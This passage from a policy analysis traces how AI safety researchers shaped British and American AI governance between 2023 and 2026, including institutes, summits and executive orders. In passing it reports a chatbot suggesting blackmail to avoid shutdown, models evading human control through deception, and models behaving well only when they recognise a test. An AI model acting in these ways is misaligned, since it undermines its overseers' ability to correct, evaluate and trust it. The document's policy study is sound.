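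The contrast is clearest in two government texts. The first, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, set out rules for developing and using AI. For the second, the study cites the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president.

| Share of all coded passages | Executive order (2023) | National Security Commission |
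|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| Militarisation | 1.60% | 10.67% |

In the order, 42 per cent of the coded passages came under "risk". The Commission's text mentioned China 696 times. A Congressional Research Service report had an even stronger military focus, with 44 per cent of its codings under "militarisation". Two of the twenty-five texts, including a 2024 State Department statement, did not treat AI as a security matter. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider whether the president's party matters as well as each body's mandate. Most of the texts that referred to threats came from Donald Trump's first term, but they have too few texts to tell whether party made a difference.

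Most of the expert texts named humanity as the referent object. The best known is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. It said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statement as macrosecuritisation in the language of threat, because it names an existential danger and compares it with nuclear war. But it names no enemy and asks for no particular measure, which helps to explain why rival companies and their critics could all sign it. It is at most half of a securitising move, because it leaves governments to decide what to do.

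The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior scientists from China and Western countries, went into more detail. Their Oxford statement of October 2023 asked governments to require registration of models above a certain capability level, and asked developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. Their Beijing statement of March 2024 warned that unsafe AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". It proposed red lines for AI systems, such as copying or improving themselves without human approval, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice, in September 2024, the scientists called for agreements between countries on how to prepare for AI emergencies.

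Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read the Dialogues' statements as risk management on behalf of humanity, without extraordinary measures. That is mostly fair, since in the Beijing statement the scientists expected research and a "prudent international governance regime" to deal with most of the danger. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also argue that governments would probably have to securitise AI before they could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability. The scientists in Oxford had already asked for registration, so the boundary between risk management and securitisation is less clear than the classification implies.

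Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, took a different view in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wanted to protect the "free world", led by the United States, against rivals such as China, a framing that other researchers consider dangerous in itself. Project 2025, a conservative policy programme, likewise called for ending American help for China's AI. An official could therefore hear from one expert that AI endangers everyone and from another that it endangers America, and choose the view that suited the agency.

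This study shows the range of arguments better than it shows how common each one is. It searched for government documents that already discussed AI in connection with security or risk, so it was bound to find many examples of both framings. At least three of the expert texts came from the Dialogues, which makes "most" a weak claim, and many of the scientists who signed those texts do not work in the United States. The study was also written by staff of an organisation concerned with global catastrophes, and it concludes that governments should manage AI as a risk, much as that community tends to recommend. The finding about humanity is still plausible, because it fits the values that Ahmed and her colleagues describe. However, the expert texts do not show that any official accepted their arguments.

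### Which warnings move the public?

Voters are another possible audience, but warning of extinction may be a poor way to mobilise them. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested eighteen messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, mainly on older people and Trump voters. Those about existential risk came last overall.

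Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth, and their difficulty in relating to events that nobody has experienced. They did not test any of these explanations. Their test also only ranks messages, so one had to come last, and choosing a message in a survey is much easier than writing to a senator. The four authors work for campaigning and policy organisations, some of which want to mobilise people against AI risks. They had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to do badly, and they admit that the result will surprise readers who were moved by it.

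In September 2026, after a week of public warnings from AI companies' own staff and executives, Politico's pollsters found that 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, Kommersant's *Politico* reported. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48 per cent of the 2,064 adults surveyed wanted to pause development, with more support on the left than on the right. These later results do not necessarily contradict those of Trippenbach and colleagues, who tried to measure what would make people act rather than what they believed.

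AI safety groups have begun to look for larger audiences. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a technical community warned about AI before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anxiety into political action. ControlAI, a British non-profit, now pays popular video makers to cover the subject, and one of these videos had 1.6 million views. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, has funded thirty projects of this kind. It has also found allies as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, but not all of them share its fear that AI could cause human extinction.

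In Haas's terms, the community is acquiring a social movement. The movement may bring votes that experts could never win alone, but the experts could lose some authority. One video maker told an audience in Berkeley about his film on an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Hardly anyone watched the film until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper. It then got ten million views.

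## Did researchers change British and international AI policy?

In March 2023 the British government treated AI mainly as a source of growth. By November it had created a state institute to test the most advanced models, and 28 countries had signed the government's declaration on AI's dangers. AI safety researchers advised on this change, and several went to work for the new institute. But the heads of the AI companies were giving the prime minister a similar warning, and he also wanted a diplomatic role for Britain, which makes it harder to tell how much the researchers contributed.

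### March to November 2023

The UK government published a white paper on AI regulation on 29 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The government asked existing regulators to apply a few principles, such as fairness and transparency, at first without any new legal duty. The white paper mentioned existential risk in a box about a proposed central office for tracking AI risks, as an example of a "high impact but low probability" danger. According to the same box, a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge still called the mention encouraging in its response, and said it looked forward to advising the government.

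On 24 April the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large general-purpose systems such as the one behind ChatGPT. The government's announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, was mostly about productivity, public services and "sovereign" British capability. Ministers also promised safe and reliable systems, but largely so that people would trust and use them.

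A month later the government's tone had changed. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". In early June he agreed with President Biden that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. By 18 June, when the government named the investor Ian Hogarth chairman of the taskforce, the taskforce's main job was safety research. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* adds that he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models. In April Hogarth had called in the *Financial Times* for a slower race to "God-like AI".

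In October, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that Sunak wanted other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". A week later, he told the Royal Society that humanity could lose control of AI completely "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He read out the experts' one-sentence statement on extinction and announced an AI Safety Institute. On 1 and 2 November, governments met at Bletchley Park and signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

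The speech was a securitising move on behalf of humanity, but a half-hearted one. Sunak told his listeners not to lose sleep over the danger, acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen, and refused to "rush to regulate". He asked for no exceptional powers. He proposed testing, shared research and an international panel of scientists. These measures are closer to riskification, and a mild form of it, because companies would submit their models voluntarily.

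### Who advised the government

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, Nitarshan Rajkumar was the only researcher with experience of the most advanced AI among the science department's roughly 1,500 civil servants. He had interrupted his doctorate to join in April. The Frontier AI Taskforce's *first progress report* (2023), which Hogarth wrote that September, credits Rajkumar with materially influencing the government's investments in AI safety. Rajkumar's arrival shortly before the change of tone suggests he may have contributed to it, but Hogarth's praise is weak evidence because he was a chairman thanking a colleague.

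The taskforce's advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who both worry about losing control of AI. It also included a deputy national security adviser, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security, and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A family doctor represented people who would use AI at work. The researchers and the security officials had different ideas of what needs protecting, and the officials served on the board well before the institute had "security" in its name. Hogarth praised the taskforce's director for his "General Groves" energy, a reference to the officer who ran the Manhattan Project.

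In *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, published that September, Politico's Laurie Clarke reported on the links between the government's new advisers and effective altruism. The taskforce's list of collaborators partly supports her account. It included Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, which tests whether models could copy themselves and survive without human help. All three came from the small network that Open Philanthropy funded. But the list also included the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits and a non-profit that studies collective decision-making. The shared funding explains how these people came to know one another, but it is weak evidence of what they told ministers or whether ministers listened.

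Other experts had some access too. The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 specialists between April and September for a background paper (GO-Science, 2023). Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, defended the attempt but noted that critics still thought the summit had a narrow guest list and dwelt too much on hypothetical doom. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), the engineer Lionel Tarassenko doubted that long-range extrapolation about AI could achieve much.

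The new AI Safety Institute did not simply become part of the safety movement. By early 2024, it had parted with both David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who returned to academic work and advocacy on AI safety, and Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work on bias and accountability. It had announced Chowdhury as a research director only the previous October.

### Would Britain have done this anyway?

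The release of ChatGPT is the obvious rival explanation. *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus*, a blog post for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), reports that some British officials called the release a "Sputnik moment", and argues that contact with Silicon Valley then pushed AI further into security policy. This explains why ministers were thinking about AI at all, but not so well why they started talking about human extinction. The white paper is poor evidence here, because it grew out of a 2022 consultation and officials may have drafted much of it before anyone had used ChatGPT. The April announcement is better evidence, since it was specifically about systems like ChatGPT and still contained almost nothing about catastrophe.

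The events between late April and late May were mostly warnings. Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and his resignation made news around the world. According to the New Statesman, there were "apocalyptic warnings" from scientists and public panic about ChatGPT before the government began to brief that it would take a harder line.

There is a stronger case that the company heads influenced Sunak than that the chatbot did. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak surprised them in May 2023 by asking why they had signed a declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting, so either Sunak had seen it early or TIME's two sources ran separate conversations together. In October, though, Sunak said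 that leaders had to act when so many of the biggest developers were warning of these risks. He would have had no such statement to quote without the researchers, but the executives' signatures made it much harder for a prime minister to ignore, and he might not have quoted it without them.

Sunak's wish for a diplomatic role explains why Britain held a summit better than it explains why the summit was about catastrophic risk. The government had talked since April of leading the world on AI safety, and in *AI Safety Summit* (2023) O'Sullivan, of the think tank Chatham House, urged Britain to take the chance to become a problem-solver. A country wanting to lead could have held a summit on jobs or discrimination instead. But the researchers' framing suited a government looking for an issue to lead on, because hardly any government had taken up catastrophic risk, while the EU was already writing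 a general AI law. Britain also had Google DeepMind and several of the leading research groups.

France offers a rough comparison with Britain. Its ministers had also seen ChatGPT and were just as keen on diplomacy, but when they hosted the summit in February 2025, they gave far more attention to investment and public benefits. This suggests that the people around Sunak made a difference. The comparison doesn't prove it, because France had its own AI developer, Mistral, to promote, and much of the alarm of 2023 had faded.

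### An institute without powers

The researchers' most solid achievement is the AI Safety Institute. By its own account, it grew from Hogarth's single civil servant to more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, took a large pay cut to leave OpenAI for the job (Perrigo, 2024, *Jade Leung*). TIME reported that the institute had about ten times the budget of its American counterpart and had tested 16 models by the start of 2025, at least three of them before release. Its staff check whether a model can help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, act autonomously, or manipulate people.

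The companies decided how deep the testing would go. British officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, and officials dropped the request and privately admitted that they should not have made it. The two sides then agreed that testers would work through the companies' own computers. The companies would not log the tests, so that they could not train a model to pass them. The testers would not enter classified information and would ask, for example, about a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that such tests could find dangers but could not rule them out.

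CEPA, an American think tank, points out that the institute cannot impose decisions on companies or governments. If a model fails a test, the institute can tell the company, but the company may still release the model. The UK government's response to the white paper consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, praised the institute's experts and kept the light-touch policy. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It won, but the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee based its case on human rights, so ministers could accept it without accepting the safety researchers' account of the danger.

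This counts against the strongest claims for the researchers' influence. Ministers adopted the measures that companies would accept and have so far delayed the one that would bind them. Sunak had his own reasons for waiting. He opposed early regulation on principle and asked how anyone could write laws for something they did not yet understand. But a government convinced that survival was at stake would have thought this uncertainty a poor reason to wait.

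### From "Safety" to "Security"

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office on problems such as fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It also gained a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Sunak had explicitly included bias in its remit in 2023. On the same day as Kyle's speech, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

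Observers disagreed about how much the renaming mattered. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, saw it as a significant change for an institute set up partly to study the loss of human control. AI Now, a research institute critical of the industry, saw the government turning towards military and intelligence uses of AI, and considers those uses themselves a danger to national security. Kyle insisted the institute's work would not change, and Hogarth, who stayed as chairman, said the work had been about security from the start.

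Kyle and Hogarth were largely right about loss of control. Ten days after Munich, ministers cited Bengio's international report and said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users (Parallel Parliament, 2025). That July the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In 2026 it was still testing whether models would go beyond their instructions. Irving kept his post, and the researchers seem to have retained much of the scientific agenda.

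AI safety researchers lost more influence over how the government described AI risk than over laboratory work. In his speech, Sunak had described a threat to humanity. Kyle (2025), in a letter to a parliamentary committee explaining why the AI Safety Institute had been renamed the AI Security Institute, listed weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and the government promised to protect "our citizens" and those of its allies. This fits national securitisation better than macrosecuritisation, except that ministers named no rival state. The renaming also weakened safety researchers' link with researchers who study bias, who might have been useful allies in a campaign for binding rules.

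### Summits and a shared report

After the Bletchley summit, Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, judged the progress "limited, but meaningful". It was unusual for China and the United States to sign the same declaration, and Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, thought Sunak had good reason to be pleased. But the declaration did not commit its signatories to any restrictions.

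At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made voluntary promises to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. Many of them have since reported on their practices to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). Opinio Juris also describes Britain's part in drafting the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first treaty on the subject. Negotiators based the treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and largely exempted national security. As with ozone, governments reached an agreement without first having to be persuaded of an existential threat.

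At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. On that account, Britain objected because too little of the Bletchley agenda remained, but siding with a new American administration that disliked international regulation was also convenient. Researchers had lost influence over the summits they had helped to start. The organisers had already dropped "safety" from the title, calling Paris the AI Action Summit, and its successor in New Delhi in February 2026 was the AI Impact Summit.

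Two other results of Bletchley lasted better. Other governments copied the British institute, and by November 2024 the AI Safety Institute counted ten such bodies in an international network. Sunak's proposal for a panel of scientists, modelled on the one that assesses climate change, led to the International AI Safety Report. The UK government commissioned the report, Bengio chairs it, and an international panel oversees the work. It sets out where experts agree and disagree, and recommends no particular policy. By October 2025 it involved more than 100 experts, and over 30 countries and international organisations backed it, according to AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

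The report by Bengio's panel gives officials who know little about AI a common account of the evidence, which is roughly what Haas thought experts offer a government under uncertainty, but it does not bind them. Britain's ministers cited the report in 2025, but they had inherited it from the government that commissioned it, so the citation is weaker evidence of its influence than one from a sceptical government would be. No AI treaty gives the panel the formal role that the ozone panels had.

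| Outcome | Highest level of influence | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak's warnings, 2023 | Frame | Lasted a few months, and company heads gave the same warning |
| AI Safety Institute | Measures, with some control of the research | No power over companies |
| Renaming, 2025 | Some control of the research, little of the public purpose | Closer ties to defence and policing |
| British frontier AI law | Attention | A promise in 2024, no bill by September 2026 |
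| Bletchley Declaration | Frame | No duty to act |
| Seoul commitments | Measures, in a weak sense | Voluntary |
| Paris declaration | Little, if any | The hosts chose other priorities |
| International AI Safety Report | Attention and part of the frame | No recommendations and no treaty to feed into |

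## Did researchers change American AI policy?

AI safety researchers got more from the American government in 2023 than from the British one, and then lost most of it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on their largest models, defined by a threshold that researchers had suggested a few months earlier. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Government testing of new models continued under Trump, but by 2026 the White House justified it mainly as a way to defend American computers.

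### The 2023 executive order

Biden signed the order two days before the Bletchley summit. It gave agencies more than a hundred instructions, on subjects from housing discrimination to visas for engineers. The rule that mattered most to safety researchers covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (individual additions or multiplications). Training on that scale would have taken about 30,000 of the best chips of the time three months. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about these training runs, their protections against theft of the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Biden based the rule on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Because companies had to comply,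 the rule was a more exceptional measure than anything Sunak proposed that autumn.

The order also described how such models might help with weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyber-attacks, and evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Officials who worry about terrorists and hackers would have thought of weapons and cyber-attacks on their own. But no agency was responsible for models that deceive their operators, and safety researchers had been writing about that possibility for years. Its inclusion in a presidential order is good evidence that the researchers had shaped part of the government's framing of AI risk.

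Experts had also published the threshold and the legal device beforehand. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors, gave 10^26 operations as an example of a simple threshold. Earlier that year Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had urged Congress to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large training runs. White House lawyers are unlikely to have invented these details themselves. However, some of Anderljung's co-authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and no known model had yet reached the threshold, so the leading companies had little reason to resist it.

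In December 2023, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that RAND had been a driving force behind the reporting rules. He relied on a researcher who knew about the drafting and on a recording of an internal RAND meeting. RAND, where some of the nuclear strategists had worked, had received more than $15 million that year from Moskovitz's foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND confirmed that its staff had helped with the order but denied that donors influenced its advice. The donations do not fully explain RAND's access, because Matheny and Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who took part, had both worked in Biden's White House before joining RAND.

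Biden had other reasons to act. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had become more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. In July 2023, seven companies had also promised the White House that they would test their models before release, so the order partly made existing promises mandatory. These causes might explain why Biden signed an order on AI, but they do not explain why it included the 10^26 threshold or the clause about deception, which were probably the result of the experts' influence.

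Bordelon had reported in October 2023 that fellows of the Horizon Institute, which the foundation also funded, were working in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and in the offices of senators who were drafting AI bills. Critics told him that this network steered lawmakers' attention towards distant catastrophes and towards licensing that would favour the largest companies. Horizon replied that it pushed no agenda and that its fellows took direction from the offices that hosted them. Even if that is true, a fellow could still have influence, because a senator who knows little about AI may rely on the fellow to say which ideas are workable. But the reporting gave much better evidence of who paid the fellows than of what they had changed, and Congress passed no licensing law.

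Some members of Congress adopted the researchers' language. Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected examples in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. Representative Don Beyer said that lawmakers could not ignore "the end of humanity" when people like Geoffrey Hinton worried about it, even if the chance was one in a thousand. Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King also cited experts, but they focused on familiar enemies, warning that foreign adversaries and terrorists might use AI to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Because Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, their collection cannot show how many legislators agreed.

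### The institute and the Gladstone report

The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Members of the House science committee soon complained that NIST might fund outside safety groups without open competition, and that research in the field was often self-referential. VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that some NIST employees objected to the expected appointment of Paul Christiano because of his links to effective altruism. The department still made him head of AI safety the next month. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute test major models before and after release. As in Britain, researchers had helped shape a testing body, but it could not stop a company from releasing a model.

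The Gladstone report shows that a government can pay for advice and still be far from accepting it. In the autumn of 2022, about when ChatGPT came out, the State Department gave a $250,000 contract to Gladstone AI, a small company founded by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris. They spoke to more than 200 people, and in March 2024 they warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity with extinction. They wanted Congress to ban training models with more than a certain amount of computing power, and to require government permission for models somewhat below that limit. They also asked officials to consider criminal penalties for publishing the weights of powerful models.

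The report carried a disclaimer that it did not reflect the views of the State Department, but headlines presented its claims as government findings. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was very unlikely to adopt the ban without an outside shock, and Congress has not adopted it. The Harrises had made a full securitising move, but the audience that could have enacted their measures did not accept it.

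The Harris brothers' account of how they reached officials complicates the idea of a donor-funded campaign. Jeremie Harris told the podcaster Liron Shapira that several people at Open Philanthropy had advised the brothers in 2020 not to talk to the government. He said they feared that officials would hear only that AI would be powerful, ignore the risk and start a Manhattan Project. The brothers followed this advice for about two weeks. This is one side's recollection, and it flatters the people telling it. If it is accurate, people at the community's main funder worried early on about losing control of how officials would use a warning, and some of the most persistent briefers had refused the funder's money.

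Other researchers adopted the language of security officials. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) presented loss of control as a national security emergency, alongside the theft of model weights and the spread of biological weapons. It proposed a hotline, emergency drills, and inspectors who would work inside AI companies as they do at nuclear plants. This approach made the warning easier for a security agency to use, but it also made it easier for the agency to keep the parts about theft and weapons and drop loss of control.

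### What the change of president left

The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, so its revocation was expected. The revocation also ended the reporting duty. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports but never finished it. The first models that probably exceeded 10^26 operations came out in February 2025, a month after the revocation. That was too late for the order to require reports on their release, although it had also covered planned training runs. California's legislature used the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and again after the order was revoked, in a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish safety plans.

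In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But the new centre's purpose was also national security. It kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was mostly about speeding up American AI, but it assigned CAISI to lead evaluations related to national security. It also called for research into making AI systems easier to understand and control, which safety researchers had wanted for years. The plan justified that research partly by the armed forces' need for systems that behave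 predictably.

Relevance to national security helps explain which measures lasted. The action plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk, while tests for weapons and hacking continued. But Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule, even though it rested on a defence law and covered models that could help people build weapons. Unlike that rule, the surviving tests were voluntary for companies. To last, a measure apparently had to suit both the security agencies and an administration that disliked regulation.

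In *Existential Risk*, a thesis that treats the AI safety movement as an epistemic community, Kalish (2025) argues that great-power competition sidelined the movement in both the United States and China. In the American case, Kalish also mentions political fragmentation and pressure to deregulate. The fate of the reporting rule suggests that these domestic causes deserve at least as much weight as great-power competition, since rivalry with China gave Washington a reason to want information about its own companies' most powerful models. The thesis covers 2015 to 2024, so it predates the events of 2026.

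Researchers also had less say over who did the testing. In 2024 the Commerce Department appointed Christiano despite objections from inside NIST. In spring 2026 CAISI got a new director, Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. He held it for only four days, because his technical expertise could not protect him from objections in the White House. Officials there were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the government, Tom's Hardware reports, citing *The Washington Post*.

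### Screening models before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which intelligence officials help to screen new models. Its immediate cause was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic announced the model in April and gave it only to selected organisations. Three days after its release, according to GZERO Media, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell summoned finance leaders to discuss the danger to banks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that on 17 April Bessent joined a meeting between Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The meeting took place while Anthropic was fighting the government in court over the Pentagon's decision to call the company a "supply chain risk".

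Officials began by expanding the existing arrangements for testing models. MeriTalk reported that on 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the new administration's priorities. Developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

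The White House was drafting an order at the same time. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made review mandatory. The version that Trump was due to sign on 21 May was voluntary and let the government examine a model for up to 90 days. He called off the ceremony about three hours before it began. He had spoken to David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

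The order he signed twelve days later cut the period to 30 days. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reported that Sacks called the change a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying a release. Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The section rules out any mandatory licence or approval.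 TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, describes the arrangement as prescreening by intelligence agencies, which is fair if "screening" means inspection, since the order gives no agency the power to block a release.

| | October 2023 order | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' duty | To report to the government | None; they may offer access |
| Models covered | Those above 10^26 operations | Those above a classified cyber threshold |
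| Dangers named | Mass-casualty weapons, cyber-attacks, evasion of human control | Cyber-attacks |
| Official who sets the threshold | Commerce secretary, after the initial figure | Director of the NSA |

Bessent was the leading advocate inside the government. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that he had privately expressed alarm at the slow pace of AI policy. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Wiles was receptive to his worries about the financial sector. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated they favoured voluntary vetting, according to Fortune (2026). Semafor reported that opponents of the May draft found support at the National Economic Council and among the vice-president's staff.

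Outside experts had less visible influence. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, note that the screening provision resembled a "kick the tires" period that Frazier had proposed with Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser. But Frazier is describing his own idea, and the resemblance alone does not show that the drafters used it. Safety groups asked for much more. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute signed a letter to Trump with Steve Bannon and dozens of other conservatives, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. The letter demanded mandatory testing, and Bannon said it also called for government approval of models. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that even officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval.

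Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who called the May order "just something doomers wanted". An opponent's complaint is some evidence that the safety movement had influence, but critics of regulation apply the insult "doomer" widely, and a source who wanted to discredit the order had a reason to use it. The order's text refers to protecting government networks, banks and hospitals from "external threats" and does not mention systems escaping human control. The government adopted what Anthropic and OpenAI could accept, shortened it to suit their competitors, and dropped the mandatory version that safety groups wanted. On that evidence, a company's discovery and a treasury secretary's fear for the banks explain the order better than the researchers' warnings about humanity do.

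The researchers may still have contributed indirectly. CAISI already knew how to test models for cyber dangers because the Biden administration had built an institute to do it. Anthropic also looked for such dangers before releasing Mythos, as safety researchers had long recommended. Without this earlier work, officials might have learned about the model's abilities later, or from an attack.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agencies finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August, but that the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had read it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Researchers outside the government therefore could not check whether the tests would detect the dangers they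 cared about. Within the government, the order had put the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency in charge and given NIST, CAISI's parent body, only a consultative role.

### Reaching legislators

Legislators are easier to study than a president's advisers because there are so many of them. In a field experiment published in *Policy Studies Journal* in 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with The Future Society, an AI think tank, to email more than 7,000 state legislators. They randomly assigned legislators to receive expert information about AI policy, a story about how AI had affected people, or, for comparison, only a general introduction to the think tank. They also varied whether a message stressed ethics or economic competition, and recorded who clicked on the links and who accepted an invitation to a webinar.

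The expert information and the stories each raised engagement by roughly 30 per cent compared with the general introduction. This is encouraging for experts, since many people assume that politicians respond only to anecdotes. But expertise gave the think tank no clear advantage over storytelling, even on a technical subject.

Random assignment makes this experiment more reliable evidence than any of the Washington cases, but the effect it measured is much smaller. Few people click on links in unsolicited emails, so a 30 per cent increase may mean only a handful of extra readers per hundred legislators, and a click does not show how a legislator would vote. The emails also went out before ChatGPT made AI a prominent political issue, and responding to them did not require accepting that AI threatened human survival. The experiment therefore supports a claim only about winning attention, the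 lowest of the four levels of influence.

On 30 September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management chaired by Josh Hawley. He put the chance that AI companies will automate their own research by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He warned that people would then depend on AI systems to explain what other AI systems were doing. He also said that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test will soon reveal little about how they behave elsewhere.

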